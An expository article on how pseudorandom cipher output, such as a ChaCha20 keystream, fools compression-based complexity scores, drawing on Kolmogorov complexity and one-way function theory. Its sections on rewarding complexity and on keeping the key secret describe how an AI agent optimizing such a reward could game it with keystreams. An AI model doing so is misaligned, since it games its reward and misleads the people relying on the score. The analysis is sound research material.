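# Pseudorandom output that fools compression-based complexity scores

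## Compression scores and pseudorandom data: the basic ideas

A compression-based complexity score rates a digital object by how badly it compresses. The procedure that assigns the score, called the scorer, runs a lossless compressor on the object and measures the code length, which is the size of the compressed result in bits. A longer code length means higher complexity. Such scores take little computation and require no knowledge of what the object means. Their systematic weakness is that the output of a cipher, or of any other cryptographic source of random-looking bits, scores close to the maximum even though a very short program produces it.

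The free compression library zlib gives very different results on three files of one megabyte each. The first holds only zeros. zlib replaces any stretch of data that repeats an earlier stretch with a short pointer back to it. One pointer covers at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits, so the best possible ratio, according to zlib's *Technical Details*, is 1032 to 1, and the megabyte shrinks to about a kilobyte. The second file holds English prose. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996), which defines the format zlib uses, puts the usual factor for English text at 2.5 to 3, which leaves 330 to 400 kilobytes. The third file holds the output of a cipher that encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key. It has no repeats for zlib to exploit, so zlib stores the data unchanged, with five bytes of overhead per 16-kilobyte block, and the file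 grows by some 300 bytes. Encryption makes data "random in nature", according to the RFC Editor's *IP Payload Compression Protocol (IPComp)*, so network engineers have to compress data before encrypting it.

A one-line program can print the zeros. No known program that prints the prose is much shorter than the best compressed copy with a decompressor attached. The cipher output can be printed by a program containing an implementation of the cipher (a few kilobytes), a loop that counts, and a key of perhaps 32 bytes. The cipher file therefore belongs near the zeros by program length, even though it ranks above the prose by code length. The example depends on the cipher having encrypted something simple, since a program that prints encrypted prose must contain the prose. But simple input is common in practice. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that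 Jax, a programming library for machine learning, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Program length has a formal counterpart. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and U is a fixed universal machine, effectively a choice of programming language. Choosing a different universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, stresses that this definition involves a decompressor, U, but no compressor. The definition gives no method for finding the shortest program that outputs x.

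Any working compressor still yields a bound from above. Attach the decompressor to the front of the compressed file, as a self-extracting archive does, and the result is a program that prints x. Hence

K(x) ≤ L(x) + c

where L(x) is the code length and c is the length of the decompressor. The bound can be very loose. The zlib developers compressed 50 megabytes of zeros to roughly 49 kilobytes, and they remark that a run-length encoder (a compressor that stores a symbol and a count) could do it in five bytes. Both figures are correct upper bounds, and they differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

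Computing K(x) itself would avoid the problem, but no program can do this for every string. Shen proves it by contradiction. Suppose a program could certify arbitrarily large lower bounds on K. Then, for any number m, a second program could search for strings with certified complexity above m and print the first one it finds. This second program needs only some fixed code plus about log₂ m bits to specify m. For large m, that total is far less than m, so a program shorter than m bits prints a string that supposedly has no program that short. The argument is a formal version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in twelve words" seems to define that number.

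So Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), cannot be computed exactly, and no computable lower bound on it grows without limit. Proof is limited too. For every sound formal theory, there is a constant beyond which the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "K(x) is greater than this" about a particular string. Shen roughly estimates that the constant is at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, for most natural choices. A megabyte of coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near eight million bits, but standard mathematics cannot prove this about that particular megabyte.

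One can at least approximate K(x) from above by running all programs for more and more steps and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. A compression-based scorer can therefore overrate an object's complexity but, apart from the constant c, cannot underrate it. An optimizer, meaning a person, program or AI agent that produces objects to score highly, can exploit this by looking for simple objects that the scorer overrates.

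Strings that can be compressed substantially are extremely rare among those picked by coin flips. For any fixed decompressor, there are 2^(n−c+1) − 1 compressed files of at most n − c bits, and each decompresses to at most one string. So fewer than a 2^(1−c) fraction of the 2^n strings of n bits can be shortened by c bits or more. For example, fewer than one string in 2^80 can be shortened by 81 bits, or about ten bytes. A scorer that gives a truly random string the highest complexity score is therefore almost always right.

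The counting argument applies to strings drawn at random, though, and an optimizer does not choose its strings this way. A cipher with a 256-bit key can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^8,000,000 possible megabyte files. These are too few to affect the counting argument, but anyone with the cipher can make one on demand.

### Time limits and cryptography

K ignores running time. The shortest program for a string may need longer than the age of the universe to print it, which makes K a poor fit wherever speed matters, as Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain. The usual remedy is a time-bounded version:

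K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) outputs x within t(|x|) steps }

The time bound t is a fixed function of the length of x, for example its cube. A program can always contain x in full and print it, so K^t(x) exceeds the length of x by at most a constant. Unlike K, K^t can be computed by running every program up to that length and stopping each one at the time limit. For a string of n bits there are on the order of 2^n such programs, so the method is practical only for very short strings.

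Whether a faster method exists is a question for cryptography, where "efficient" means running in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, with coin flips allowed. A one-way function is a function f that is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. In the definition that Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use, every efficient algorithm A must satisfy, for a random x of n bits,

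Pr[ A(f(x)) is a preimage of f(x) ] ≤ μ(n)

where μ is negligible, meaning that it eventually drops below 1 divided by any polynomial. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists.

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random seed s into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. To make "tell" precise, take an efficient test D that answers 1 or 0, and compare how often it answers 1 on the generator's output and on a truly random string u of the same length:

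gap(D) = | Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

If the seed has k bits, D is a distinguisher when, for some polynomial q,

gap(D) ≥ 1/q(k) for infinitely many k

and G, which maps k bits to n > k bits, is a pseudorandom generator when no distinguisher exists, that is, when for every efficient D and every polynomial q,

gap(D) < 1/q(k) for all large enough k

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. In practice, engineers treat a good cipher encrypting a counter as such a generator, with the key as its seed.

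### Easy to decompress, hard to compress

A pseudorandom generator G turns a k-bit seed s into an n-bit string x = G(s). The seed and the generator's code together form a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most k plus a constant. Because the generator is fast, K^t(x) is also at most k plus a constant, as long as t allows for the generator's running time. A truly random n-bit string has, with high probability, a K^t close to n. The difficulty is in recovering s from x.

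*Compression of Samplable Sources* (Trevisan, Vadhan and Zuckerman, 2004) distinguishes time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which requires only decompression to be efficient, from practical compression, which requires both compression and decompression to be efficient. No practical compressor can shorten a pseudorandom generator's outputs, because it could then be used to tell them apart from random data, an observation the paper credits to Levin. Yet each output has a short description that decodes quickly, namely its seed. Finzi and colleagues quantify this difference for a generator that turns k bits into n. The time-bounded complexity of an output is at most k + c, but the best efficient probability model of the outputs needs more than n − 2 − nε bits on average, where ε is negligible.

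Theorists have a reason for timing only the decompression. *Organized Complexity* (2016) argues that how likely the world is to contain an object depends on the work of producing it. A scorer, however, receives the finished object and has to work backwards to a compressed description, so its budget limits compression time.

*Optimal probabilistic polynomial time compression and the Slepian-Wolf theorem* (Bauwens, 2018) describes the trivial method of working backwards from x, which is to run all programs up to a given length in parallel and keep the first that prints x. This takes exponentially longer than decompression. If the scorer knows which generator the optimizer used, it can instead try every seed, about 2^k of them. For a 128-bit seed, a machine that tests a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

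*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies search methods that learn about a candidate program only from how much of the target it reproduces. Silva proves that in the worst case, the number of candidates they must try grows exponentially with the number of program parts that must change together before the score moves. A cipher key is a natural example, since a key with one wrong bit gives output that matches the target no better than chance. This result needs no unproved assumption. Silva also proves a broader result under the assumption that one-way functions exist: every polynomial-time method fails to find a short, fast program for almost all strings in a certain family, although each string has one.

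In *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022) add the length of a description to the logarithm of the total time that compression and decompression take, so saving one bit offsets a doubling of the time. Finding a k-bit seed by brute force scores about 2k on this scale, because the seed and the search each contribute about k. Under a strong hypothesis about the security of generators, there are efficiently produced strings for which no method scores substantially lower. A score of 2k is still tiny compared with the length of a megabyte file, so the logarithm gives little sense of how long a search of 2^k steps takes in practice.

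The gap between the two directions also appears with infinite sequences. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) compares two rates of information per bit. The first is K^t, the length of the shortest fast program for an opening stretch of the sequence, divided by the length of that stretch. The second is based on an efficient gambling program that bets on each bit after reading the earlier ones. A parameter s sets the odds, which are fair at s = 1 and get worse for the gambler as s falls. This second rate is the lowest s at which some efficient gambler can still win without limit, so it is lower for more predictable sequences.

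The two rates are equal for every sequence when computing time is unlimited, and also when memory is limited to a polynomial. When time is limited to a polynomial, they differ for some sequences if one-way functions exist, and the difference can come arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1. When the difference is close to 1, a fast program can print the sequence from almost no information per bit, but efficient gamblers do hardly better than they would against coin flips. Nandakumar and colleagues also prove a converse. If the two rates differ in this way, with probability 1, on sequences that an efficient sampler draws from a short seed, then one-way functions of a slightly weaker kind exist. The gap between printing and predicting is therefore closely tied to cryptography and is not just a result of how current compressors work.

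### Rewarding complexity

This matters because complexity scores can be used to train AI agents. A reinforcement learning agent learns from a numerical reward, and it is hard to write one that captures what people want without building in some narrow aim of the designer. Complexity looks like a neutral substitute. A program can measure it quickly without a human judge, and a world that an agent has stripped bare or filled with copies of one thing scores low, as it should. In *How to Pick Strawberries Safely*, for instance, Buckley, O'Hare and Collier reward an agent for maximising the visual complexity of its environment, which they offer as an objective alternative to rewards that bring in subjective and self-centred motives.

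An agent that optimizes a reward of this kind has an advantage over the scorer. It can choose the key first and then generate the data from it, while the scorer would have to search for the key. The questions are whether such an agent can game every scorer that has limited computing power, and whether doing so requires more computing power or cleverness than the scorer has, or only a secret key.

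## An encrypted stream scored by a fast compressor

The simplest way to fool a compression-based scorer is to give it the output of a stream cipher. A stream cipher expands a short key into a long run of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It encrypts a message by XORing it with the keystream, which outputs 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. Encrypting a file of zeros therefore yields the keystream itself, so an optimizer with a random key can turn a highly compressible file into one that zlib cannot shrink.

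### The file and its two lengths

D. J. Bernstein's cipher ChaCha20 is a good example because its full definition is short. As Nir and Langley specify it in *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (2018), the cipher starts from sixteen 32-bit words. Four are constants, eight hold the key, one holds a block counter, and three hold a nonce, which is a number the user must never repeat under the same key. The cipher then applies 80 "quarter rounds", each of which performs four additions, four XORs and four rotations on four of the words. Finally, it adds the starting words back in and outputs 64 bytes. For the next 64 bytes, it raises the counter by one and starts again.

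A file of 8,000,000 bits takes 15,625 such blocks. At just under a thousand operations per block, that is about 15 million operations, which take about 15 milliseconds on a machine that performs a billion a second.

A fast compressor cannot shorten the stream, so the score is about 8,000,000 bits. But the key and a short program are enough to reproduce the stream. Nir and Langley's pseudocode for the block function, including the quarter round, is about two dozen lines, and a compact implementation takes a few thousand bits. With 4,000 bits for the program and 256 for the key, the score is nearly two thousand times too high. With a more ordinary implementation of a few kilobytes, it is still several hundred times too high.

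The error grows with the length of the file, because the score rises in proportion to the length while the description grows only by the few bits needed to state the new length. The 32-bit counter allows 2^32 blocks per key and nonce, which is 256 gigabytes, or about 2.2 trillion bits.

### Why no fast compressor can do better

The proof that every fast compressor fails, including those that nobody has written yet, turns a successful compressor into an attack on the cipher.

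Let C be a fast lossless compressor and let n be 8,000,000. Build a test D that runs C on a file x and looks only at the length of the result:

D(x) = 1 if C(x) has at most n − 41 bits, and 0 otherwise

First run D on coin flips. The earlier counting argument, applied to a saving of 41 bits, gives for a random file u

Pr[D(u) = 1] < 2^−40

or less than one in a trillion. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) gives the same bound for Kolmogorov complexity and adds that it still holds when every program may consult some fixed string. A compressor therefore gains nothing on coin flips from a built-in dictionary, however large.

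Now run D on keystreams. Suppose that C saves 41 bits on just one keystream in a thousand. Writing G(s) for the keystream under a random key s,

gap(D) > 0.001 − 2^−40 ≈ 0.001

Even an advantage of 0.001 is disastrous for a cipher. According to Nir and Langley, ChaCha20 is designed for 256-bit security, which means roughly that no attack should beat trying keys one after another. A compressor that performs a hundred operations on each byte uses 10^8 operations per megabyte. With the same number of operations, an attacker could try about 2^17 keys and would find the right one with probability 2^−239.

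The small advantage also adds up over many files. An attacker might have 5,000 files that are either all keystreams under separate random keys or all coin flips. The probability that C shortens at least one of them by 41 bits is above 99 percent if they are keystreams and about five in a billion if they are coin flips.

So either C does not exist or ChaCha20 is broken. This argument rules out C only if ChaCha20 is secure, which no one has proved.

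The threshold of 41 bits is arbitrary, and using every threshold at once gives a bound on the average saving. Suppose no efficient test has a gap above ε. Then C saves c bits or more on a keystream with probability below 2^(1−c) + ε, for each c from 1 to n. Adding up these probabilities gives

average saving < 2 + nε

If ε is one in a billion, the average saving on a megabyte is just over two bits. Finzi and colleagues state the same limit for efficient probability models.

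D never runs the decompressor, so the argument rules out even a fast compressor whose files would take centuries to unpack, as long as each file has only one possible original. If the compressor sometimes fails, the decompressor must be fast too, because the distinguisher has to run it. Karanko writes out the proof for this case in *Different Flavours of HILL Pseudoentropy and Yao Incompressibility Entropy*. The distinguisher compresses a string, decompresses the result and checks whether the original came back. A compressor that always outputs n − 41 bits can restore at most 2^(n−41) different strings, so it succeeds on n coin flips with probability at most 2^−41. If it succeeds noticeably more often on keystreams, the check distinguishes keystreams from coin flips.

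Karanko's version also covers files that are only partly keystream. It shows that if no efficient test can distinguish a source from one whose most likely output has probability at most 2^−k, then no fast compressor and decompressor can reliably store the source's outputs in fewer than k bits. An optimizer could overwrite the faintest detail in a photograph with a million bits of keystream. The photograph would look much the same, but its code length could not reliably fall below a million bits.

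### From compressors to all efficient scorers

The counting step used the fact that C is a compressor, but the rest of the argument works for any procedure that outputs a number. Let S be an efficient scorer and let τ be the score above which its designer calls a file complex. Suppose S rates all but a fraction δ of random files at τ or higher. If no efficient test has a gap above ε, then

Pr[S(G(s)) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − δ − ε

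Running S and comparing the score with τ is an efficient test, so the fraction of keystreams it classifies as complex can differ from the fraction of random files by at most ε. If it classifies 99 percent of random files as complex, it must do the same for very nearly 99 percent of keystreams.

S can be a neural network, a battery of statistical tests or a weighted sum of twenty measures. S can also use random bits, because *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines a distinguisher in a way that accounts for the test's own randomness.

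The same reasoning holds at every threshold, so the distribution of scores on keystreams matches the distribution on coin flips to within ε. Adding another efficient measure to lower the scores of keystreams therefore doesn't help, because it will lower the scores of random files equally often and by the same amount.

Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, states the principle for a generator that turns a 1,000-bit seed into ten billion bits, using the compressor gzip as an example of a test. He also describes tossing a coin a million times, running gzip on the record, and repeating this as often as one likes. The record never shrinks by more than one percent, since fewer than one in 2^10,000 of all million-bit strings can shrink that much, and Shen thinks this regularity deserves to be called a law of nature. But an experimenter who unknowingly recorded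 a generator's output would see the same regularity. Shen concludes that we cannot rule out a world whose initial state can be described in a few thousand bits and where every recorded series of coin tosses is highly compressible in principle.

The result also applies to time-bounded complexity, K^t, which would score these files correctly. With a time limit long enough to run the cipher, K^t is below 5,000 bits for a keystream and at least n − 40 for all but one in 2^40 random files. An efficient program that computed K^t, or even estimated it to within a factor of ten, would therefore separate the two kinds of file almost perfectly. If the cipher is secure, no such program exists. Goldberg and colleagues report the general result that, if secure one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given string has a program of a given length that prints it within a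 given time.

A scorer might instead test for a narrower kind of simplicity, such as whether a small circuit can compute any bit of the file from its position. Goldberg and colleagues describe such tests as "natural properties". A test must run in time polynomial in the length of the string, accept at least half of all random strings, and reject every string whose bits a small circuit can compute. ChaCha20 defeats this approach too. Its block counter is an ordinary input, so one can compute any block without computing the earlier ones. A circuit of fewer than 100,000 logic gates, with the key wired in, can output any chosen bit of the 2.2-trillion-bit keystream. A scorer that reliably rated such files as simple and most random files as complex would be a distinguisher for ChaCha20.

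All of this shows only that a keystream scores about the same as coin flips, so a scorer that rates coin flips low also rates keystreams low. Measures that count structure and leave out noise depend on this.

### Language models as compressors

A stronger scorer might replace zlib with a language model, a neural network that predicts the next symbol of a text. Arithmetic coding, which Goldberg and colleagues describe for a file of bits, turns any such predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in two, in proportion to the model's probabilities for a 0 and a 1. It keeps the part for the actual next bit, then repeats the process inside that part. After the last bit, the width of the remaining interval equals μ(x), the probability that the model gives to the whole file x. A binary fraction of about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits identifies the interval. The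 decoder recovers the file by running the same model and repeating the divisions.

A model that always gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.15 bits to encode each bit of the file, while one that always assigns 0.5 gives no compression. The code length is the sum of log₂(1/probability) over the symbols that occur, and developers train language models to minimise this sum.

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proves what this search can achieve on the output of a pseudorandom generator. He treats a trained model as a probability distribution μ whose next-bit probabilities a polynomial-size circuit can compute. He also assumes that μ gives no file a vanishingly small probability, so every code length is at most some bound M that is polynomial in n. Neural networks usually meet this condition because the function that turns their raw outputs into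 probabilities never returns zero.

The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖μ), which is the average number of extra bits it costs to store files drawn from P with a code designed for μ. Let P be the distribution of the generator's outputs under a random seed, and let U be the uniform distribution, which gives all n-bit files equal probability. Fortnow's Theorem 6.1 then states:

if KL(P‖μ) ≤ KL(P‖U), then KL(U‖μ) is negligible

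The condition on the left means that the model needs at most n bits per keystream on average, no more than storing the files as they are would take. It implies that the model must be almost exactly uniform.

The proof uses the excess code length, f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n. Its average over keystreams is at most zero, by assumption, and its average over coin flips is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. Suppose a test accepts x with probability equal to the code length of x under the model, divided by M. Its acceptance probabilities on coin flips and keystreams then differ by the difference between the two averages, divided by M. Because the generator is secure, this gap is at most some negligible ε, so the averages differ by at most εM. KL(U‖μ) therefore lies between 0 and εM, which is negligible because M is only polynomial in n.

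Fortnow also covers models that give some files a vanishingly small probability. He mixes a tiny share of the uniform distribution into the model and applies the theorem to the mixture. The conclusion is slightly weaker, that the total difference between the model's probabilities and the uniform ones is negligible.

The theorem shows that an efficient model cannot save bits on keystreams, and that a model that breaks even on them must treat their bits as uniformly random. KL(P‖U) is n minus the key length, or 7,999,744 bits for the example file, but no efficient model can recover a noticeable part of that. Fortnow reads the theorem as an illustration of how machine learning copes with complexity in general, by representing a result as chance when the model cannot compute its cause.

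Larger models and longer training do not help compress the encrypted stream. Fortnow's setting treats the trained weights as advice given to the circuit and ignores the time spent finding them, so the theorem already covers months of training. It also covers models that reason in steps or write and run their own code. Fortnow argues that these abilities let a shallow network carry out any polynomial-time computation, which his circuits can also do. A model that runs code can run ChaCha20, but it does not have the key needed to reproduce the stream.

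A language model trained on ordinary text does not satisfy the theorem's condition. It assigns most of its probability to text, so it will probably need more than n bits to encode an n-bit keystream. The general statement about efficient scorers still applies, so the model's code lengths for keystreams and for coin flips follow almost the same distribution. If the scorer stores a file unchanged whenever the model would lengthen it, both kinds of file score about n.

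### What the secret key contributes

All these results assume that the optimizer draws the key at random and keeps it from the scorer. For any single key s, a compressor that succeeds is easy to write. It generates the keystream under s and compares it with the file, then outputs a single 0 if they match and a 1 followed by the file if they don't. This shortens the matching file by 7,999,999 bits and lengthens every other file by one bit. Such a compressor is consistent with the proof because it succeeds on only one key in 2^256. Even a compressor that carried a list of a trillion keys, about 32 terabytes of data, would recognise a random keystream with a probability of only about 2^−216.

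A careless optimizer can lose this protection by using a key that a scorer can guess. It might reuse a key from Nir and Langley, who print sample keystreams for programmers to check their work against, including one under a key of all zeros. A scorer could try those keys first. An optimizer might also derive its key from the current time in whole seconds, which leaves about 32 million candidates if the scorer knows the year. Testing each candidate takes a single block of keystream, so a scorer running a billion operations a second can test them all in half a minute.

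The key must also stay out of the file. If it is anywhere in the megabyte with the keystream directly after it, a scorer can try every run of 32 bytes as the key and compare the resulting block with the bytes that follow. That takes about a million trials, or one second.

Reusing the same key, nonce and starting counter for two files is another risk because the files will be identical, and a compressor that sees both can replace the second with a pointer to the first. Changing the nonce for each file avoids this, and Nir and Langley accept a simple counter to generate the nonces.

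If the optimizer keeps one key for a long time, some compressor does well on all of its files, but that compressor is hard to find. In Fortnow's example, the data are pairs of a random block and its encryption under a fixed key. Anyone with the key can compute either half of a pair from the other, so a model with the key in its weights could store the pairs in half the space. A training procedure that found those weights from the pairs alone would have broken the cipher.

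As Shen remarks, anyone who sees the seed can tell at once that the sequence has very low complexity. Here the key is the seed, and using it to check the example file takes 15 milliseconds, the same time as making the file.

A scorer with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying all 2^256 possibilities, which would lower the score to under 5,000 bits. Keystreams are so rare among all possible files that it would almost never mistake a random file for one. But at a billion billion keys a second, the search would take about 4 × 10^51 years. The key therefore protects the optimizer only from scorers with limited computing power, which includes every scorer that anyone could build.

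### Which side needs more computing power

The optimizer can fool the compressor even with much less computing power. Goldberg and colleagues distinguish the pseudorandom generators of complexity theory, which may run for longer than the tests they have to fool, from those of cryptography, which must be fast and withstand tests that run for much longer than they do. ChaCha20 is a cryptographic generator.

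Suppose the scorer can use a million times as many operations as the 15 million that the optimizer used on the file. If it uses them all to try keys, it can try about 2^34 and finds the right one with probability 2^−222. Doubling the number of operations only doubles that probability. With a cipher that accepts keys of any length, the optimizer could cancel each doubling by adding one bit to the key, which takes one more coin flip.

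The optimizer can use a published cipher such as ChaCha20 without understanding why it is secure. It only has to supply a key of 256 random bits and keep it secret. It needs no information about the scorer, whereas attacks that use no secret have to fit the file to one known scorer. A keystream made today will, with overwhelming probability, also get a random file's score from an efficient scorer that someone designs next year, even if the designer knows that the file came from ChaCha20.

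## How far the argument depends on unbroken cryptography

The proof that no fast compressor can shorten a keystream assumes that ChaCha20 is secure. If someone broke ChaCha20, an optimizer could switch to another cipher. The method would fail completely only if one-way functions did not exist, because every pseudorandom generator would then be insecure.

### A world without one-way functions

Haitner, Mazor and Silbak (2022), in *Incompressiblity and Next-Block Pseudoentropy*, work out how well a fast compressor could do in that world. Their result covers every samplable source, meaning every efficient program that turns coin flips into files. The Shannon entropy H of a source is roughly the smallest average code length that a compressor with unlimited computing power could reach. Without one-way functions, an efficient compressor and decompressor could come within about two bits of it. A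 stream cipher with a random 256-bit key has an entropy of at most 256 bits, so its megabyte keystreams would shrink to about 258 bits each. (Strictly, the theorem is about ciphers whose keys can grow, so it says nothing about one fixed key length.)

Haitner and colleagues prove that if the bits of a source are harder to predict than its entropy accounts for, one can build a one-way function from it. So if one-way functions don't exist, some efficient predictor gets close to the true probability of each next bit, and arithmetic coding turns that predictor into such a compressor. The more obvious method, inverting the source program and storing the coin flips that produced the file, can fail because a program may use far more coin flips than its outputs have bits of entropy.

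"Efficient" here means polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use in practice. Suppose using a k-bit key takes k² steps and recovering it takes k^10. The cipher is broken by the formal definition, but with a 10,000-bit key the optimizer needs 100 million steps to use the key and the scorer needs 10^40 to recover it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, makes the same point about a proof that P = NP, whose effect on cryptography would depend on how fast the resulting algorithms were.

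### Building a generator from any one-way function

If one-way functions exist, the optimizer can always get a pseudorandom generator. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved this in a 1999 paper.

The easy case is a one-way function f that permutes the n-bit strings, because f(s) is then random whenever the seed s is. Goldreich and Levin showed how to pick a random "hardcore" function h for which h(s), a few bits long, looks random even to someone who knows f(s) and h. Together, f(s), h and h(s) therefore form a string that looks random and is a few bits longer than s and h combined. Feeding part of the output back in as the next seed produces as many bits as the optimizer needs.

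Most one-way functions send several inputs to the same output, so f(s) has fewer than n bits of randomness. Liu and Pass outline a fix for functions whose outputs each have about 2^r preimages. In that case, f(s) has about n − r bits of randomness, and s has another r bits that f(s) does not determine. Hashing f(s) and s separately extracts all but a few of these bits, and the hardcore bits more than make up for the loss.

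When the number of preimages varies, nobody knows how much randomness to extract from each one. Håstad and colleagues introduced pseudoentropy to handle this. A source has pseudoentropy k if no efficient test can tell it from some source with k bits of true entropy. They used f to build a source with more pseudoentropy than entropy, took many independent copies, and hashed them down to a string that is longer than its seed but looks uniformly random.

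### K^t and one-way functions

These constructions start from a one-way function, and for decades the candidates were particular problems such as factoring. Liu and Pass found a general problem whose difficulty is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions, and it is the problem of computing K^t. They call K^t mildly hard on average if there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm A satisfies, for a random n-bit string x and all large enough n,

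Pr[ A(x) ≠ K^t(x) ] ≥ 1/p(n)

For every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n, where ε is any positive constant, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average.

Liu and Pass get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t by defining a function f that runs programs. Its input is a length ℓ and a string of n + c bits, where c is large enough that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could compute K^t(z) by trying to invert (1, z), then (2, z), and so on, and reporting the first length that works. The answer is right unless the inversion fails at length K^t(z).

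An inverter is only reliable on typical outputs of f, however, and z is a uniformly random string. But f picks each length with probability 1/(n+c), and the shortest program for z has at most n + c bits, so f produces z together with its true length with probability at least

2^−(n+c) / (n+c)

This probability is smaller than the uniform probability 2^−n by a factor of at most 2^c(n+c), which grows linearly with n. The error rate on random strings is therefore at most that factor times the inverter's error rate. If K^t is mildly hard to compute, every efficient inverter must fail on a noticeable share of inputs. This makes the function weakly one-way, and a theorem of Yao's converts any weakly one-way function into an ordinary one-way function.

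In the other direction, an algorithm that computed K^t correctly on every string would break any generator, including ChaCha20. Mild hardness is a stronger condition because it also rules out algorithms that are sometimes wrong. The 2^256 keystreams are such a tiny share of all megabyte files that an algorithm could be wrong on all of them and still have an error rate of practically zero.

Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only on the order of log n bits to its seed and whose outputs keep all but about log n bits of the seed's entropy. It has so many outputs that an algorithm with a small error rate on random strings must also be right on a good part of them. On those outputs, the algorithm computes values of K^t slightly below those of random strings, which is enough to tell the two apart.

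The theorem also covers rough estimates. Scoring every megabyte file at 8,000,000 bits gives a result within 46 bits of K^t for all but about one in 64 trillion random files. According to Liu and Pass, an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than this could be used to break one-way functions.

### Near-optimal compression of files that someone made

Scorers rate files that someone produced, which need not resemble coin flips. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proves an equivalence for such files, using Kolmogorov complexity without a time limit. One-way functions exist if and only if there are a samplable source and a constant c for which every efficient compressor satisfies, at all large enough n,

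Pr[ the result is a program for x of at least K(x) + c·log² n bits ] > 1/100

For a megabyte, log² n is about 526, so a compressor counts as almost optimal if it gets within a small multiple of 526 bits of the true complexity.

If one-way functions do not exist, earlier work by Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby gives an efficient algorithm for estimating the probability D(x) that a source produces the file x. A counting argument shows that K(x) is close to log₂(1/D(x)) for nearly all outputs, so the algorithm also estimates K(x). Bauwens and Zimand showed that a compressor given a good estimate of K(x) can quickly produce a program for x of almost that length. Running that program to recover x may take an extremely long time, but a scorer needs only the program's length.

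The scorer would not even have to know which generator the optimizer used. It could apply the method to a source that picks a program at random and runs it for, say, n³ steps. Any fixed generator fast enough to finish in that time makes up a fixed share of this source, however small, while the method can push its own error rate below 1 divided by any polynomial. For long enough files, the scorer would therefore be right about that generator too. (The guarantee holds at infinitely many file lengths, though perhaps not at all of them.)

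If one-way functions exist, Zimand uses a source that flips a coin and outputs either a truly random n-bit file or the output of a generator whose seed is at most n^(1/3) bits, which is 200 bits for a one-megabyte file. Generator outputs make up half of the source, so a compressor that fails on them can't have a low error rate. A test that accepts files that compress to fewer than √n bits, or about 2,800 for a megabyte, would accept at least 57 percent of the generator's outputs and only slightly more than 45 percent of random files, which would break the generator.

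### Hard files that nobody can produce

All these statements about average-case difficulty are equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. None of them is known to follow from P ≠ NP, which concerns the worst case. If computing K^t were hard only on a few strings that no efficient program could find, an efficient optimizer would gain nothing from them.

The optimizer needs a file together with its short description, which correspond to a hard problem and its solution. Liu and Pass recall from work by Impagliazzo that one-way functions are equivalent to being able to sample such pairs. Impagliazzo used the name "Pessiland" for a hypothetical world where random problems are hard but nobody can generate them with their solutions. Haitner and colleagues' compressor would work in Pessiland, so an efficient optimizer would fail there even though many problems remained hard.

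Hirahara partly connected worst-case hardness to average-case hardness by showing that if K^t is hard to approximate in the worst case, then no efficient algorithm can compute it on most strings while admitting failure on the rest. Liu and Pass also need to exclude algorithms that give wrong answers without warning, which can be much easier to find. Their example is random logical formulas with n variables and 1,000n conditions of three variables each. Almost none of these formulas has a solution, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is nearly always right, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for these formulas that is never wrong and usually gives an answer.

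### Files that resist compression without looking random

A file that looks random resists compression, but the converse may be false. *Computational Analogues of Entropy* (Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson, 2003) compares the pseudoentropy of Håstad and colleagues with an older definition by Yao, which counts the bits that an efficient compressor and decompressor need. The two definitions agree for sources that look uniformly random, but Yao's measure can be higher for sources with less pseudoentropy.

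*On Pseudoentropy versus Compressibility* (Wee, 2004) shows how far pseudoentropy and compressed size can differ when every program may consult an oracle, a black box that holds a random function f. This function turns each k-bit seed into a different n-bit file. The oracle computes f(s) for any seed s and reports whether a given file is an output of f. Programs can therefore recognise the outputs easily, so with k = n/2 the outputs have a pseudoentropy of only about n/2. Yet no polynomial-size compressor and decompressor can store them in n − ω(log n) bits, where ω(log n) is any amount that grows faster than log n. For circuits with a trillion gates and files of 8,000,000 bits, the saving is at most about 100 bits plus a constant, although the files have only 4,000,000 bits of entropy.

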